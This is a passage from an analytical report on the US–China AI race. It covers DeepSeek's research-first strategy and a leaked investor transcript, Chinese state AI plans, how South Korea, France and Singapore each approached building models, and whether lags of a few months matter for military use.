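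Tang's June forecast was partly right. In AISI's new cyber tests in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the restricted model that Fable 5 is based on. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3.1 Pro only reached a level that American models had passed in April, two months before Fable 5 came out. K3.1 Pro was also made by Moonshot, while Z.ai's own next flagship missed its November date.

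### DeepSeek's ambition to lead

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has rejected following as a long-term strategy. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he argued that the real gap between China and America was between imitation and originality. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power to match the results of the best foreign ones, because their model design and training were half as efficient and so was their use of data. He said DeepSeek would try to fix both inefficiencies through its own research, publish its findings, and leave most applications to other companies.

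Liang said at the time that he had no short-term plans to raise money. Two years later DeepSeek raised more than RMB50 billion ($7.4 billion), including RMB20 billion from Liang himself, according to Sinocism (2026). The new investors have not obviously changed his priorities. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that senior managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercialisation.

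A supposed transcript of Liang's meeting with investors leaked in July 2026. Bloomberg has not verified it, but people familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that he suspended a second funding round partly out of frustration at online reports of his comments. That suggests at least some of the transcript is genuine. In extracts translated by the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang puts a general-purpose agent first, starting with coding, and gives financial and medical agents lower priority. Above all, he wants each model to help DeepSeek's own researchers build the next one faster.

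The transcript also shows that DeepSeek still has a lot of ordinary catching up to do. Liang says that half of its core researchers are labelling data, and that DeepSeek can't afford as much expert labelling as the American labs. He considers continual learning the most important unsolved problem, but says nobody has found a method that works. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now.

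DeepSeek's claim to do original research is well founded, since other labs, including Moonshot, have built on its designs. However, its models have arrived months after American ones of similar ability. Liang may well intend to lead, but so far DeepSeek has led mainly in making models cheaper to train and run.

### What China's government is paying for

China's national plans put more emphasis on using AI than on having the best model. According to Brookings, the government's AI Plus initiative promotes AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care, and a related programme focuses on factories. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists "embodied AI" as a target industry, which includes robots and self-driving vehicles.

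The AI Plus plan issued by China's State Council in August 2025 set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also called for stronger foundation models, more computing power and better data, but set no date for matching American models. The plan did not divide a budget between frontier models and applications, so investments are a better guide to how much the state spends on each.

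The national AI investment fund put RMB1 billion into DeepSeek's funding round, about 2% of the total and a twentieth of what Liang put in. Shanghai's Xuhui district invested in StepFun. Liu and Han report that local subsidies can also make Chinese computing cheaper than Nvidia's. But private investors supplied most of the money in DeepSeek's round, so a national plan that favours robots and factories is poor evidence that Chinese labs have stopped trying to reach the frontier.

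Graylin similarly argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that commercial competition produced China's open-model strategy. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. The state can still intervene, and has recently pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

Some people close to the Chinese government want a more original approach. Song-Chun Zhu, a Peking University dean and a member of China's top political advisory body, has called for independent thinking and a strategy like that of the board game Go, in which the overall position matters more than isolated victories. His remarks, reported by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are not government policy, though advisers like him can influence it.

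### One race or several?

Brookings sees Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products as well as on the quality of their models. Gul adds that perhaps no single Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders at everything, because different companies could lead in different fields, as ByteDance has in video. Having dozens of developers also protects the country if one or two fail. In the leaked transcript, by contrast, Liang thinks China wastes resources by having far too many companies building the same kind of model, and he expects three or four to remain in real competition.

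Liang also represents the view that progress in specific fields will follow from general capability. According to ChinaTalk's account of the transcript, he argues that business and consumer products will be trivial to make once a truly general intelligence exists, and that AI that can improve itself would then solve robotics too. If he is right, a lab that specialises in robots today is working on a problem that a general lab will later solve more easily.

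People in Washington often hold a stronger version of this idea, that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a lasting strategic advantage. Graylin disputes this, arguing that AI has no clear finish line and that rivals can reproduce the leader's work. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. These are good objections to a permanent advantage, but they are weaker against Liang's argument, which doesn't depend on a finish line. A temporary lead in general capability could still help a country in many fields at once, especially if AI is speeding up research.

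The controlled comparisons partly support Liang. General models overtook BloombergGPT on most financial tasks and still beat many specialised medical models. Factories are a harder case, because they must still install robots and retrain workers however good the model is. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. If China got each level of model capability six months after America but its factories adopted it a year faster, they would be using it six months before American ones. Better general capability would outweigh that advantage only if it also made adoption much faster.

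### South Korea, France and Singapore

Smaller countries face the same choice with far less money, and three of them chose differently:

| Country | Strategy | Support | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Build general models at home | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) | Five teams chosen in August 2025; two eliminated in January 2026 |
| France | Back one general lab, Mistral | Investment through the state bank Bpifrance, and public contracts | Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025 |
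| Singapore | Specialise in South-East Asian languages | S$70 million (about $52 million) | The SEA-LION family of open models |

South Korea has made fast following an official target. Its science ministry asked for models that reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models released in the previous six months. It also required original work, and eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that its model used a component trained by Alibaba. The originality requirement rules out one of the cheapest ways for Korean teams to catch up, but it also makes the country less dependent on foreign labs. The budget is small for the task, given that Z.ai alone spent $318 million on research and development in the first half of 2026.

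Singapore accepted that dependence and specialised on top of another lab's model, as the makers of the materials-science model did. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen3, with extra training on South-East Asian languages. It ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on the programme's own test of those languages. For about an eighth of South Korea's budget, Singapore got a useful model in a field that the leading labs had neglected, but it will need others to keep publishing good base models.

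France's Mistral builds its own general models, and private investors pay most of the cost. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025. The French government's purchases may matter as much as its investment, because they give Mistral a customer that values European control as well as performance.

### Does a lag of months matter to armed forces?

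Armed forces have long used narrow AI systems. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, began in 2017 with software to pick out objects in drone video. More recently, armed forces have favoured general models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral.

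Chinese records suggest the same, though they are less complete. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen 2025 tenders from Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A year earlier, it reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's small Llama models for intelligence work. Neither report proves that a system is in service, because a tender shows only what a buyer wants and a research paper only what researchers tried. American officials have gone further, alleging that DeepSeek supports China's military and intelligence services. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from blacklisting the company to avoid raising tensions.

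Graylin argues that a lag of a few months matters less to an army than the time it takes to approve and install a model. High-level American security accreditation can take over 12 months. He cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. The gap between two armies is

lag in the field = lag between public models + follower's delay − leader's delay.

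If the leader takes 20 months to put a model into service, a follower whose models are six months behind catches up by doing so in 14. Graylin believes Chinese agencies face much shorter testing delays, but gives no figures. The American delay could shrink quickly if commanders decided newer models were worth the risk.

Hacking is the most likely exception, because a model can search for security flaws without anyone building it into a weapon or retraining troops. Graylin replies that such leads are brief, since the publicly available GPT-5.5 soon rivalled Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in cyber tests. But a brief lead may be enough, because in the about four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a country could have patched many of the flaws such a model finds or used them against an opponent.
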